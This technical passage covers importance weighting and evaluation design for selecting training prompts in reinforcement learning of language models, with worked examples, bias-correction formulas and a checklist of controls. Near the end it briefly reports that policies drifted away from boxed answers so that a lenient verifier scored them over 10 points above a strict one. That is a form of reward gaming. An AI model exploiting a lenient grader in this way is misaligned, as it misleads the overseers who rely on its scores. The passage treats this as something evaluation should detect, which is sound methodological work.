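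Suppose the policy solves prompt A 90% of the time and prompt B 30% of the time, and the developer wants the average with equal weight on both, which is 60%. If the selector draws A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, the unweighted average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%. The importance weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for A and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for B, which bring the average back to 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.3 = 60%.

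The correction makes each draw noisier. A draw of A contributes 2.25 and a draw of B contributes 0.1875, so the variance is 0.68, compared with 0.09 if the selector drew both prompts equally often. The weighted estimate therefore needs about 7.6 times as many draws for the same precision. The variance is high because A supplies three quarters of the average but the selector rarely draws it. Weighting can also reduce noise when the selector draws the prompts that contribute most more often. If it drew A 75% of the time, every draw would contribute 0.6 and the variance would be zero.

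If the selector never draws A, then $q(A)=0$ and A has no usable weight. B's weight becomes 0.5 and the estimate is 15%. The missing 45 points are A's contribution, which we can't recover by reweighting B's results.

The uniform share solves this problem and also limits the weights. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) derives this limit. If a share $\alpha$ of draws comes from the target distribution $t$, then $q(x)\ge\alpha\,t(x)$, so the weight $t(x)/q(x)$ is at most $1/\alpha$. If the target is uniform and eight of 64 places are drawn uniformly, no weight can exceed 8. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) points out that the variance can still be much higher than with the best selector alone.

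Labelling needs a different weight, because each prompt leaves the pool once it has a label and the probabilities of the others change. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive one for this case. For the $m$-th of $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ prompts, it is

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability of the prompt chosen at that point. All weights are 1 if the selector draws uniformly. For the first of 1,000 labels from 10,000 prompts, a prompt with five times the uniform probability gets a weight of 0.28, and one with half the uniform probability gets 1.90. A rule that always takes the highest score gives every other prompt a probability of zero, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing uniformly a small share of the time.

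They found removing the bias helps some models and harms others. In linear regression, the weights brought the fitted line close to the one they would have got by labeling the whole pool. In a neural network of about 80,000 parameters that classified images of digits, the weights slightly reduced test accuracy, even though the weighted estimate had no bias and no more variance than the unweighted one.

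Farquhar and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active selection favours difficult examples, which makes the loss higher than it would be on the whole pool. In the neural network, these two biases partly cancelled, so removing the selection bias left the overfitting bias without an offset. Linear regression barely overfitted, so its selection bias was mostly not cancelled. Farquhar and colleagues expect the correction to matter more when the data are very unbalanced and less when the training data already differ from the test data.

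They didn't test language models, but a large language model resembles the neural network more than the linear regression. Reinforcement learning gives another reason for caution. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, selection seemed to help by moving training towards easier prompts, and weights that fully restored the pool's average would undo this. The weights are more clearly useful for evaluation, which involves no further training. A developer can use them to estimate a reward model's accuracy on the whole pool from labels that active selection collected.

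### What a credible report must show

| Evidence | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|
| A random baseline at equal total cost | Ignoring the cost of screening, discarded groups and re-tests |
| A retuned baseline | Crediting selection with a gain that a better learning rate also gives |
| Several seeds | Mistaking a lucky run for an improvement |
| The topic mix before and after selection | Attributing a change of subject matter to better choice by difficulty |
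| Results on filtered-out prompts | Missing lost skills or useful prompts that the filter removed |
| A quality measure not used for selection | Rewarding the selector for exploiting its own score |

The two-stage plan trains for 500 steps, while a random baseline with the same number of responses can train for about 1,000. With equal computing time, the baseline gets fewer than 1,000 steps, because screening responses aren't used for policy updates and so take less time than training responses. In Singh and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain GRPO spent 61% of its time on updates. If a screening response takes the remaining 39% of a training response's time, the baseline gets about 700 steps.

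Another useful control is a training run on 3,500 prompts drawn at random within each topic, with the same topic proportions as the selected set. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of choosing particular prompts from the effects of a smaller pool and a different topic mix. Chakma and colleagues used random removals of equal size in their training test, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a comparison with random sampling at the same domain ratios.

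The baseline also needs its own learning-rate search. Doubling the baseline's rate was enough to match the filter on one of Singh and colleagues' models. Trying three rates for both methods means six runs per seed, so a developer may want to tune with a few seeds and then run the final comparison with new ones.

Results can vary enormously between seeds. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) compares plain GRPO with a method that adjusts problem difficulty during training, using arithmetic puzzles:

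| Seed | Plain GRPO | Adaptive difficulty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43.2% | 45.8% | 2.6 points |
| 43 | 47.0% | 58.9% | 11.9 points |
| 44 | 7.7% | 25.1% | 17.4 points |
| 1 | 7.7% | 39.9% | 32.2 points |

The adaptive method was better with every seed, by an average of 16 points, but a 95% interval for the paired difference runs from about −4 to 36. The paper doesn't claim statistical significance. Adding seeds also doesn't correct for testing on an unusual model. Baroian and Berger warn against testing GRPO methods only on Qwen2.5-Math, which can improve even with meaningless rewards, so a report should include at least one model from another family.

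A report on the topic mix should count each topic's mixed groups as well as its prompts, because a topic can keep its quota of prompts and still contribute almost nothing to the updates.

Testing both policies on the prompts that the filter removed would favour the random baseline, which trains on some of them. The developer can instead set aside 500 prompts before training, screen them like the others and train neither policy on them. With the shares assumed above, the filter would keep about 175 and remove about 325, and the developer can report results for the two sets separately.

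The independent quality measure should catch changes that the training reward misses. In one of Singh and colleagues' studies, the drift away from boxed answers put the lenient verifier's score more than 10 points above the strict verifier's in 49 of 408 evaluations. After they retrained the affected configurations with the strict verifier, no such gap appeared in 2,196 evaluations. For open-ended requests, a second reward model may share the first one's biases, so the final comparison should include human judgements of responses to randomly drawn prompts. The judges should not be told which policy wrote each response.
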